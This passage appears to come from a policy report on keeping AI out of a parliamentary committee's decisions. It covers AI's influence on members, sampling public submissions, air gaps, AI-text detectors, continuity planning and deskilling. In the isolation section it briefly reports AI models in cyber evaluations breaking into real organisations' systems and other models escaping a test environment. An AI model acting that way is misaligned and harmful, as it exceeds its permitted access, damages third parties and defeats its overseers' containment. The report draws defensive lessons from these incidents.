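The hardest objection to answer is that people who use AI are still influenced by it when they take part in these channels. A committee member who has used AI every day for two years may have formed her opinion of the benefits law in conversation with a chatbot and taken her figures from an AI summary, so her first judgment may already be partly the AI's. An "AI-free" discussion could then give AI-influenced views the authority of independent human judgment, which might be worse than an openly AI-assisted debate in which everyone knew to be careful.

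There is good evidence that AI affects how people later talk to each other, although much of it concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened for unscripted speech. They used words that had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often speakers would have used the words it uses unusually often if it had not been released. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate, then fell below it as people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI and newer models arrived. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, with the caveat that AI may only have amplified a change already under way.

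Experiments give firmer evidence of cause. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether such words carry over into face-to-face conversation. In the first study, 97 people answered customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either warm or formal, then talked to an interviewer about the work. Each remark shared an average of 3.00 words with what that person's ChatGPT had written, compared with 2.79 for text from the other version. The difference is small, but it appeared after a short session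 and with no AI in the conversation. In a second study, teams solving a puzzle adopted a voice assistant's names for the puzzle's objects.

Borrowed words can matter in politics. If all twelve members say "manual processing" when they mean a caseworker listening to a claimant, they make the interview sound like something to get rid of. The results on inherited errors are more worrying because they concern judgments.

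The committee therefore can't claim that its members are free of AI influence, only that they have kept AI out since the day they took up the question. That still prevents AI from adjusting to the debate as it happens. The opinion model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose AI has already moved the members' average opinion from 0.5 to 0.54 before they meet. If they then exchange views without AI, the average stays at about 0.54, but if AI mediates those exchanges, with the same stubbornness and pull as in the earlier example, it rises to about 0.59. Keeping AI out of the discussion doesn't undo the first shift, but it prevents more than half of the total shift.

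The committee can also look for sources that AI has not shaped. Recent documents are less and less likely to qualify. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that, by late 2024, AI had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in company press releases. Current shares are probably higher. Members can visit a benefits office, hear from claimants and caseworkers, and read evaluations of automated systems from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These older evaluations will be of little use for judging current models, but they can show how claimants managed to contest a wrong decision.

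Open questioning gives some protection against influence that a member can't see in herself. A colleague can ask where a figure came from and why it supports her conclusion. If she can only say that a chatbot supplied it, the committee can find the original source or leave the figure out. This works badly when all twelve members have absorbed the same assumption, because nobody will think to question it. So the committee should invite some witnesses who disagree with its members and, if possible, some who rarely use AI.

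These measures reduce the objection but do not remove it. The accompanying suggestion that an openly AI-assisted debate would be safer is weak, because warnings did not reduce the influence of biased autocomplete, and in the last picture experiment they made no significant difference while the AI was on.

### Submissions and petitions

A parliament has much less control over how the public writes to it. If a claimant asks a chatbot to draft her letter, AI has shaped her evidence before the committee opens it. The committee could accept only spoken evidence, but that would exclude people who can't travel or are afraid to speak. Rejecting letters that look AI-written would be worse, because it would penalise people who struggle to write, and a letter drafted by AI can still describe a decision that really was wrong. For written submissions, the boundary has to start when they arrive.

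Staff can then read a random sample themselves. If 10,000 people write in and 1% of them mention a particular problem, such as the system mistaking one claimant for another with the same name, a sample of 300 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions it. If a company that sells the software then uses AI to send another 40,000 letters, all worded differently, only 0.2% of the letters mention the problem, and the chance falls to about 45%. Staff would have to read about 1,500 letters to get back to 95%.

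The committee could ask AI to find and merge the company's letters, but the AI might also merge letters from claimants who had suffered the same mistake. The committee would do better to sample people instead of letters. Each person would confirm their identity and count once, however many letters they sent. Claimants may fear that a complaint will affect their payments, so an office separate from the benefits agency should check identities and keep them confidential.

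Petitions raise a similar problem, because institutions often treat the number of signatures as a measure of public concern. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI makes citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising signature drives and tailoring persuasion to each voter. He illustrates this with a fictional 2029 campaign that does in days what used to take activists years. Part of this is already possible. In experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, chatbots persuaded more people to sign real petitions.

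A real person's signature still counts if a chatbot persuaded her to sign, much as it would if a canvasser had. If the law requires a debate once a petition reaches 100,000 signatures, parliament should hold one. But the committee should not treat the number as evidence of how many people cared about the issue before the campaign began. It can learn more by inviting randomly chosen signers to explain what they want.

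### Disability and translation

A strict ban on AI would exclude some people. A deaf member may rely on live captions, and a member who can't use her hands may type with software that predicts words. The committee needs exceptions that let them take part on equal terms without opening the whole channel to AI.

Whether a tool needs an exception depends on what it does to the content. Software that reads a document aloud passes on the same words, so it needs no exception under the definition used here. Captions that reproduce speech are similar, though they contain mistakes that a human captioner or a check against the recording can correct. A tool that summarises a report for a member with a reading disability determines what she learns from it. A trained assistant who reads with her, or more time, may serve her better, but she should have the final say on what she needs.

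Predictive typing is a harder case because it can shift what people write and think, but a member who selects letters with her eyes might manage only a few sentences an hour without it. The committee could slow down the debate, take questions in writing the day before, or set her software to suggest single words instead of whole sentences. If none of this is enough, she should use the full tool, because one member's predictive software is a much smaller risk to the decision than losing her contribution.

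The committee should use a human interpreter for translation when one is available. Interpreters can change meanings too, but the committee can ask them what a speaker meant by a phrase. If no interpreter is available, using machine translation to read a letter is better than ignoring it. The committee should keep the original with the translation and have someone who reads the language check any passage it relies on. The claimant should also be able to correct the translation before the vote.

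The minutes should record what kind of tool the committee allowed and at which stage, without naming the member or her disability. Otherwise, some people would have to disclose a medical condition to do their job.

### Illustration: rules for a protected meeting

No parliament has adopted these rules. They show how the committee could apply the stricter options to its main meeting on the benefits law.

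1. **Period.** From the day the committee takes up the law until the vote, members and their staff do not consult AI about it.
2. **Question.** Members write the question and list the options. The list includes keeping the present system.
3. **Evidence.** Every member reads the core documents in full. They include first-hand accounts from claimants and caseworkers, and at least one evaluation from before November 2022.
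4. **Public.** Staff read submissions from 300 people chosen at random. Ten of these people may speak to the committee.
5. **First judgment.** Before the discussion, each member writes down a position, the main reason for it and what would change it. "Undecided" is a valid answer. The clerk keeps the papers sealed until after the vote.
6. **Discussion.** No AI output enters the room. Anyone may ask where a claim came from, and the committee does not rely on a claim that nobody can trace. If a factual question remains open, a librarian looks for the answer.
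7. **Access.** Members may use tools that read text aloud, caption speech or help them type. A member who needs a tool that summarises or composes text agrees its use with the clerk beforehand.
8. **Translation.** A human interpreter translates. If none is available, the committee may use machine translation under the checks it has agreed.
9. **Drafting.** A human drafter writes the text from the committee's instructions. Members read the final version in full.
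10. **Vote.** Members vote by name. Anyone who has moved away from their first judgment adds a sentence explaining why.
11. **Result.** The clerk writes the minutes and the members write a page of reasons. The page gives the date from which the committee excluded AI and lists any exceptions.
12. **Mistakes.** A member who has used AI by accident tells the chair, who records it without penalty. The committee then decides whether to reopen the discussion.

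## Isolating the channel and finding leaks

The rules for the protected meeting assume that the committee can keep AI output out of a room and can find out when it has failed to. Armies, intelligence agencies and power companies have spent decades isolating computers that hold secrets or run dangerous machinery. The committee could copy some of their methods, although nobody designed them to keep AI-written memos out of a meeting.

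### What an air gap keeps out

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and other systems. Organisations combine it with rules about people and objects. The US Department of Defense (DoD) runs separate networks for classified information, and its staff may send such information only over those networks or with encryption approved by the National Security Agency. They may not switch to an outside messaging app just because it is more convenient or seems secure. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports Related to Using Non-DoD-Controlled Electronic* (2025) sets out three conditions that must all be met for an exception: there is an emergency or another critical need; the official tools are unavailable, impractical or unreliable; and the use serves a government mission.

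Staff still have to carry files across the gap, often on USB drives. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a US standards institute guide for organisations that run industrial machinery, recommends encrypting the drives or carrying them in a locked container, controlling who may use them, training staff, and wiping each drive before disposal. Staff should also compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, before and after the transfer, because changing even one letter of the file changes the hash.

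These measures would be of some use to an AI-free channel, but each has a gap.

| Measure | What it would do for the committee | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Cuts off online chatbots and AI search answers | A model stored on a laptop, which needs no connection |
| Controlled file transfer | Shows who brought in a document and that nobody altered it on the way | AI text in the original document |
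| Ban on personal devices | Stops members consulting AI during the meeting | What they asked it the night before |
| Secure room | Gives inspectors one place to check | Work done anywhere else |
| Activity logs | Show which programs ran on the committee's computers | Work on a home computer |
| Inspection | Finds forgotten connections, and AI features that an update has switched on | AI use that left no trace on those machines |

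The committee's task is easier than a spy agency's in one way. An AI-free channel only has to control what comes in, whereas an air gap usually also has to stop secrets getting out. The committee could broadcast its meeting live, so its room doesn't need soundproof walls or shielding against eavesdroppers and should be much cheaper.

Controlling what comes in is harder. Security software can recognise many viruses, but an AI-written memo is an ordinary document and passes every check NIST recommends. The committee would therefore do best to provide the computers itself, with a word processor that has no AI features, and to ask where each document came from before accepting it.

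### How isolation has failed

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, where the control systems had no internet connection. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from*, reports that the worm started at five outside organisations with close links to the nuclear programme. Schneier, in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes the security analyst Ralph Langner's conclusion that contractors, who were authorised to enter the plant, then unwittingly carried the worm in on their own devices.

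The consultants, universities and interest groups that send the committee reports are its equivalent of contractors. The committee can't inspect how they work, but it could give most weight to reports whose authors will appear in person, and ask each author beforehand which parts AI drafted or summarised.

In 2008, a worm spread through US military networks on thumb drives and reached classified systems. It was a variant of an older worm that a security firm had rated a very low risk. The military took nearly 14 months to remove it and banned thumb drives for more than a year (Shachtman, 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later said that until then "we did not think our classified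 networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security training. People dispute whether foreign spies planted the worm, but any infection would have been hard to clear because the military didn't know what equipment it had.

An institution needs a full list of its devices and programs before it can declare a channel AI-free. A clerk could draw one up for twelve members and their staff in a few days, but a whole parliament would struggle, especially where members buy their own tools.

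On 15 March 2025, US forces attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. Two to four hours before the strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to post aircraft types and strike times in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. PBS reports that the chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense’s Reported Use of a Commercially Available* (2025) accepts that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details, but concludes that he broke the rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app.

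Hegseth spent that day in a secure room at his home and had several secure ways to send the same officials the same updates, so a lack of equipment can't explain his choice. Convenience might explain it, but that is a guess.

The reasons are clearer in some earlier cases. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven previous reports on unapproved messaging. Some staff had used their own laptops and video apps at the start of the pandemic because their offices were not ready for remote work. An air force team in Romania had never received the equipment it needed to communicate by approved means. Others trusted outside apps because they looked secure. The inspector general recommended that the department provide approved tools that meet people's needs and are easy to use.

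An AI-free channel can follow that advice only in part, because it will always be slower than a chatbot. But it can offer librarians who answer quickly, a drafter who is free when members need her, and a realistic timetable. A member who gets 400 pages on Thursday for a meeting on Friday will be tempted to have AI summarise them, even if she has agreed in writing not to.

The inspector general also describes a setup in Hegseth's Pentagon office, where security rules banned phones. In February 2025, his communications staff ran a cable from a screen, keyboard and mouse inside the office to his personal phone outside. They considered this compliant, but the inspector general could not determine whether it was, because officials from the Office of the Secretary of Defense had removed the system by late April. If a committee banned only phones and laptops, that would invite a similar setup, with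 a chatbot running next door and its answers shown on a screen in the room. The committee's rule should therefore cover AI output in any form, not only the devices that produce it.

The most recent failures come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to break into fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed some 141,000 test runs in July. That review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed some of them. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January but came to light only in August.

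Everyone involved had assumed the tests were isolated because the documents described them that way. Anthropic now thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. A committee can do this cheaply. Before each meeting, a technician tries to reach a chatbot from every computer in the room, then looks for AI models stored on the machines. People should also check a sample of the logs themselves, because an AI search can miss things and would bring AI back into running the channel.

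OpenAI had a different kind of failure that month, when its models escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw that testing the connections in advance would not have revealed. This kind of failure matters less here, because the committee is trying to keep out convenient tools and careless habits and has no powerful model to contain.

### The conclave and the jury

The papal conclave is an old institution that isolates people instead of machines. The conclave that elected Pope Leo XIV in May 2025 brought 133 cardinals to the Sistine Chapel. They gave up their phones and slept in a Vatican guesthouse, without newspapers, television or contact with the outside world. Security staff searched for hidden devices, and the Vatican switched off its mobile phone signal on the afternoon the conclave began. The cooks, drivers and doctors who looked after the cardinals also swore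 an oath of secrecy, and anyone who broke it faced excommunication. The cardinals elected Leo on the second day, on the fourth ballot.

This isolation is about as complete as it can be, but it began only after the cardinals had been meeting for two weeks with access to their phones and the press. If one of them had asked a chatbot to compare the candidates during that time, its answer could still have influenced his vote.

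A court that sequesters a jury keeps the jurors in a hotel under guard and screens their news and phone calls. Few courts do this now because it is hard on jurors. In O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial, sequestration lasted about nine months. Ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates left before the verdict, and most of the panel protested when the judge replaced some of their guards.

Most jurors instead promise not to look into the case and go home each night. Some break the promise. In *Are Juries Fair?*, a 2010 study of courts in England and Wales, Cheryl Thomas found that 12% of jurors in high-profile cases admitted searching online for information about their case, compared with 5% in ordinary cases. The true figures were probably higher. Parliament has since made such searches a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

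Jury trials, unlike the conclave, control evidence from the start. Jurors are supposed to learn about the case only in the courtroom, where each side can challenge what the other presents. The committee could borrow from both. During the weeks members spend reading documents and hearing witnesses, it would rely on their promises, as most courts do. For the last day or two, when they discuss the law and vote, it could keep them together without devices.

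It should not cut them off from people, though. Unlike a juror, who has to ignore public opinion, a member of parliament needs to hear it. A basic phone without internet access would let her talk to constituents, or to a child who is ill at home. Confinement also creates pressure to agree. The Catholic Church made confinement a rule in the 13th century partly for that reason, after the cardinals took almost three years to choose a pope. A committee that wants careful deliberation should let its members sleep at home if the discussion runs on, and accept some risk that they will break their promise.

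### Finding out who has used AI

Much of the AI that could leak into the channel will be shadow AI. Rey notes that the parliamentary officials who met in Rome saw it mainly as a sign that official tools do not meet people's needs. Punishing people for using it would make it harder to learn what those needs are.

Even the extent of such use is hard to determine. The DoD inspector general asked the Pentagon's intelligence office to assess how widely staff used unapproved messaging apps. The office replied that it couldn't, partly because of privacy, and offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027. The inspector general considered this inadequate and too late.

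Survey researchers have a method that would meet the privacy concern. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they used AI on protected work. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the total still gives an estimate:

share who used AI = 2 × (share who answered "yes") − 1

If 260 of 400 staff (65%) answer "yes", the estimate is 30%. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. That is precise enough for a parliament to judge whether its rule has a serious problem, but the method is useless for a committee of twelve.

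Signed declarations are the simplest check on individuals. They make sure that people know the rule, so no one can later claim ignorance. They work badly when the question is vague. A member who is asked whether she used AI may honestly answer "no" after reading the AI summary at the top of a search page. Asking about particular acts would be better, such as reading a search summary, having a document translated or accepting suggested sentences. The dispute over President Lee's use of Gemini showed that the consequences of an honest answer matter too, so under its rules the committee records accidental use without penalty.

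Drafting histories give stronger evidence. A word processor can save each version of a document with the time of every change. A report that someone wrote without AI over three days usually shows false starts, deletions and moved paragraphs, while pasted AI text appears all at once. But a person can also paste her own notes or retype a chatbot's answer. Staff may also write less freely if a manager can see every deleted sentence. The author could instead keep the history herself and show it only if someone questions the work. The history would then mostly protect honest people, who could use it to show that they did the work.

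The committee can also question authors in person, as a university examines a doctoral student on her thesis. Members might ask the author of a report what she left out, which source she trusted least and what would have changed her conclusion. Someone who has worked through the material can usually answer, but so can someone who had AI write the report and then studied it carefully. The questions therefore test whether an author understands her report more than whether she wrote it. This is still useful, because an author who understands her report can defend or correct it before the committee. The questions won't reveal subtler influence, since the writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues sincerely regarded the AI's topics as their own.

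### AI-text detectors

Detection software estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. Suppose a parliament runs it on 1,000 documents, 100 of them written by AI. If the software detects 90% of the AI-written documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags 90 AI-written documents and 18 human-written ones. People therefore wrote one in six of the flagged documents. The software also misses ten AI-written documents.

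The better people follow the rule, the less a flag means.

| AI-written, out of 1,000 | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught | Innocent texts flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 10 | 2% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 10% |

In a channel where only 1% of documents break the rule, most people flagged by a detector with a 2% false-positive rate have done nothing wrong. A clerk who writes 50 honest memos a year has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the detector reacts to style, so it would rarely flag some clerks and would flag others repeatedly.

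Detectors' measured error rates vary widely. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students and found that they wrongly flagged 61% on average. By 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes of either kind. Newer models have come out since that test, and error rates measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

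A parliament can measure an AI detector's false alarm rate using its thousands of memos from before ChatGPT's release, practically all of which were written by people. If the detector flags none of 1,000 such memos, its false alarm rate on similar text is probably below 0.3%. The test is fair only if the detector was not trained on those memos. The result will also become less reliable as people pick up AI's vocabulary, because the detector will be more likely to flag text that clerks wrote themselves.

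People who rely on their own judgment to spot AI text may do worse. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, which was already a year old when the study appeared. Participants had to pick the human text. Those who learned after each pair whether they had been right became more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. A committee chair is in a similar position to the second group, because she rarely finds out whether her suspicions are correct. Her task is also harder, because she has to judge a memo on its own instead of choosing between two texts.

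All these methods look for AI writing, so they would miss a memo that a person wrote from an AI summary, even if the summary had determined everything in it. A detector is also an AI system, so if the committee used one to decide which letters from the public to read, AI would be selecting its evidence. A flag on a staff document is reasonable grounds for a conversation and a look at the drafting history, but not for discipline.

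### Would anyone notice a change?

Election officials have a related problem with voting machines, because nobody can prove that a large program is free of faults. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposes getting around this with software-independent voting systems, in which an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

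A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a fault could alter the votes and officials would have nothing to compare them with. A scanner that counts paper ballots can pass, even if its software is faulty, as long as voters mark the paper themselves and officials keep it, because a hand count would show the difference. A stronger version of the test also requires that officials be able to correct the result from the paper without holding the election again.

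The equivalent question for the committee is whether an undetected error or bias in an AI system could undetectably change the committee's decision. The committee can rule this out at some stages by keeping the originals, so that it can check an AI transcript against the recording, a translation against the letter and a summary against the full report.

Suppose AI has summarised 200 documents, and ten of the summaries leave out something important. If staff pick 40 documents at random and read them in full, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They should pick the documents after the AI has finished, so that nobody knows in advance which summaries to take extra care over. When they find a serious omission, they can go back to the originals and repair the damage.

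This approach fails when AI advises members on what to conclude. An election's correct result can be found by counting the marks on the ballots, but there is no record of what the committee would have decided without AI. The closest substitute is the sealed first judgments, which can show that seven members changed their minds but not whether the cause was AI or a colleague's good argument. Comparison with an AI-free panel working in parallel could reveal a bias across hundreds of benefit claims, but not in a decision on a single law.

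The test therefore helps the committee choose between the strict and loose rules for each stage. The committee can allow AI to transcribe, translate or search for documents if it keeps the originals and checks a sample. It should exclude AI from framing the question, weighing the evidence and advising on the vote, because those stages have no original to check a biased answer against. Searching falls between these two groups, since a search tool can omit a report that nobody knows about. A librarian could repeat a few of the searches by hand to look for omissions.

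Someone also has to carry out these checks. Paper ballots reveal a fault only if officials count some of them. The committee would need staff who can still read a 180-page report unaided and notice what its summary left out.

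## Continuity plans, skills and drills

Governments already plan how to keep lawful authority and essential work going when a flood closes a ministry, an attack takes down its network or nobody can reach the minister. This planning is called continuity of government, and an institution that wants an AI-free channel as a fallback can copy much of it. But planners assume that staff will know how to do their jobs once they reach a working desk, and staff may not know how if AI has done their reading and drafting for years.

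### How continuity planning works

The United States publishes unusually detailed continuity rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) binds every department and agency of the executive branch. Each must list its essential functions, the work it can't put off even in a disaster, and name a senior official responsible for each function. It must then identify the people, equipment, information and buildings each function needs, and any single loss that would stop it. Its plan must keep these functions going for at least 30 days, with emergency staff at work within 12 hours.

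The right-hand column of the table below is an inference, since FEMA did not write the directive with AI-free work in mind.

| Element | What FEMA requires | What an AI-free version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Essential functions | A list of work that can't wait, with an official responsible for each function | A note of every step that now depends on AI |
| Orders of succession | At least three positions that can take over from a leader, in order | Successors who have made such decisions without AI |
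| Delegations of authority | Written powers, with their limits and the conditions that start and end them | One named person who may switch the AI off, and another who may restore it |
| Alternate sites | A second place to work, with separate power and internet where possible | Computers without AI features |
| Essential records | Protected copies, and another way to reach them if the usual one fails | The law, the rules of procedure and key past decisions on paper |
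| Communications | Four methods, in a fixed order | A printed contact list that no assistant manages |
| Exercises | One for each essential function at least every two years, and every year for the most important | A whole decision, from evidence to signature, with AI off |

FEMA wants at least some successors to work far from headquarters, so that one disaster can't remove everyone. Distance doesn't help if the minister and a deputy 500 miles away both rely on the same faulty AI assistant. Agencies must also be able to hand a function over to staff in another region. A ministry could choose a regional office that still does much of the work by hand.

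The four communication methods are called PACE, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. FEMA's examples are the internet, a mobile phone, a satellite phone and a mobile radio system. Staff work down the list until they get through. A ministry would have to check each method for AI, because an AI assistant may sort the inbox and screen calls. Software can also imitate a colleague's voice, so the printed list should include a code word or a number to call back.

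Paper records need more upkeep than people expect. An official using a printed benefits code two years out of date could refuse someone a payment she is now entitled to. FEMA requires a yearly review of essential records, but if a law changes often, someone should replace the printed pages after each amendment.

A hot alternate site runs around the clock and can take over at once, a warm one needs up to 12 hours, and a cold one has no staff until an emergency. Decision channels can be graded the same way. A written procedure that is kept for emergencies is a cold channel, while a team that does part of its normal work without AI every week is close to a hot one. FEMA encourages agencies to spread their daily work over several places so that they depend less on moving everyone in a crisis. Similarly, a ministry should always do some of its ordinary work without AI.

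FEMA also warns against confusing a plan to restore computers with a continuity plan, because a restoration plan does not cover how work continues while the computers are down. A contract with a second AI supplier has the same gap. It would have helped the parliament whose provider switched off its model, but staff would still have needed a way to work until the replacement was ready.

Smaller bodies can use simpler versions. FEMA's circular (2024) applies the federal approach to states, local governments, companies and charities. CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Continuity Capability Evaluation* (2025), a checklist from the US cybersecurity agency, has separate scores for succession and delegated authority. The federal requirements may change. They rest on a 2016 presidential policy, but the White House's *Executive Order 14146* (2025) refers to a newer one from January 2025. In March 2025,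 the White House ordered a review of all national continuity policies.

### Plans for AI emergencies

No government appears to have published a plan for what to do if it loses its AI tools or can no longer trust them. FEMA's rules on succession, records and communications don't mention AI. Classified plans may cover these situations.

Governments have begun to plan for emergencies caused by AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among its concerns. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, this made China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to.

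British planning otherwise treats AI mainly as an outside danger. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), mentions AI in connection with deepfakes that divide communities and lower trust in institutions. Ministers are also revising the War Books, the government's instructions for moving the country to a war footing (Defence Online, 2026). When an MP asked whether the next national list of risks would include loss of control over AI, a minister replied that the government keeps all its risks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

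A plan for rogue AI agents would not cover how a ministry should brief its minister the next morning without AI. The two emergencies could also happen at once, because officials might first learn that a widely used model is unsafe while they are using it to write the response.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on US infrastructure, that the time to prepare is limited. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course, and they think remedies will become far more expensive once AI is built into essential systems. They cite as a precedent the power and water companies that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper is about infrastructure, but an agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI would face the same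 rising cost.

### Working by hand after a failure

In October 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to cyberattacks by urging organisations to plan how they would operate without their computers. BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told* reports that these plans should be kept on paper or offline and explain how teams will communicate without work email. A letter from ministers, published at the same time, told business leaders to rehearse for the worst case. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that businesses should make their suppliers plan and test as well. For a ministry, those suppliers would include its AI provider.

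London hospitals had to work this way the year before, after criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for hospitals in the south-east of the city, on 3 June 2024. Staff went back to paper, and porters carried blood results to the wards by hand. The two worst-hit hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. They couldn't match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors. Synnovis took until late autumn to restore nearly all of its services. King's College Hospital later said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

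Working on paper kept these hospitals open but slowed the flow of information, so doctors had to choose whom to treat first. A ministry without AI would face the same kind of choice and should decide beforehand which work it will drop. The attack cut off the doctors' information, but they still knew how to diagnose and operate. A ministry's staff might lack the skills to do their own work without AI.

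Most failures are much shorter. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day. The next day, the US aviation authority stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that in both cases a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards missed. Nobody has linked either failure to AI. A ministry can get through a day like that by using telephones and waiting, so such a short outage gives little evidence of whether its staff could manage without AI for a month.

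### What happens to skills

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen for the doctor. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced the software and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

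The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills, and it recommends caution about this study. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and each period lasted only three months. Changes in patients or season could explain part of the drop. The drop may have been anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

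| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two countries used slightly different measures. The Polish figures count procedures that found a precancerous growth, while the Norwegian figures count those that found any growth of at least five millimetres. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as Poland's, but they don't rule out a fall half that size.

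AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from AI, and after they stopped using it, their results were about the same as at the start, adjusted for differences between patients. However, they were also gaining experience over those roughly two years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later performance by doctors who trained with AI, although it covers only six doctors. Deskilling is therefore a real possibility in this field, but it has not been established.

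A doctor performing colonoscopies repeats the same search several times a day, and a second doctor can check whether she missed something. Someone who drafts laws may write only a handful a year and learn about a loophole only when a company uses it. Drafters could therefore lose more skill than the Polish doctors did without anyone noticing.

Research on pilots is more useful because it separates physical skills from mental ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. Reading evidence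 and weighing options are closer to navigation than to flying by hand, so they may be among the skills that fade faster. The finding about wandering minds suggests that an officer who reads an AI briefing critically will keep more of her ability than one who only signs it.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, after it found an increase in manual handling errors. Since 2019, it has required simulator training that includes flying slowly by hand and coping manually with unreliable speed readings. A ministry can likewise have its staff practise working without AI when the work is easy, but nobody has a simulator that can reproduce a year's work on a law.

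The case closest to office work involves ordinary software. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using a program that had long handled its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The staff discovered only after the program was gone that they no longer understood how to do the work themselves. The study covered a single firm and relied on employees' reports. Still, these professionals had been responsible for the program's results all along, just as a clerk who approves AI summaries is responsible for the summaries.

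The evidence on whether relying on AI weakens lawmakers' skills is mostly opinion. Ryan Calo, the law professor who questioned the wording of the Krell amendment, told NPR that legislators who depend on AI may never learn the craft of writing laws. Coglianese worries that they could stop thinking problems through. Zhi and colleagues found that some people who started with a chatbot remembered documents less well, but that was the effect of one session, and years of use could do more or less damage.

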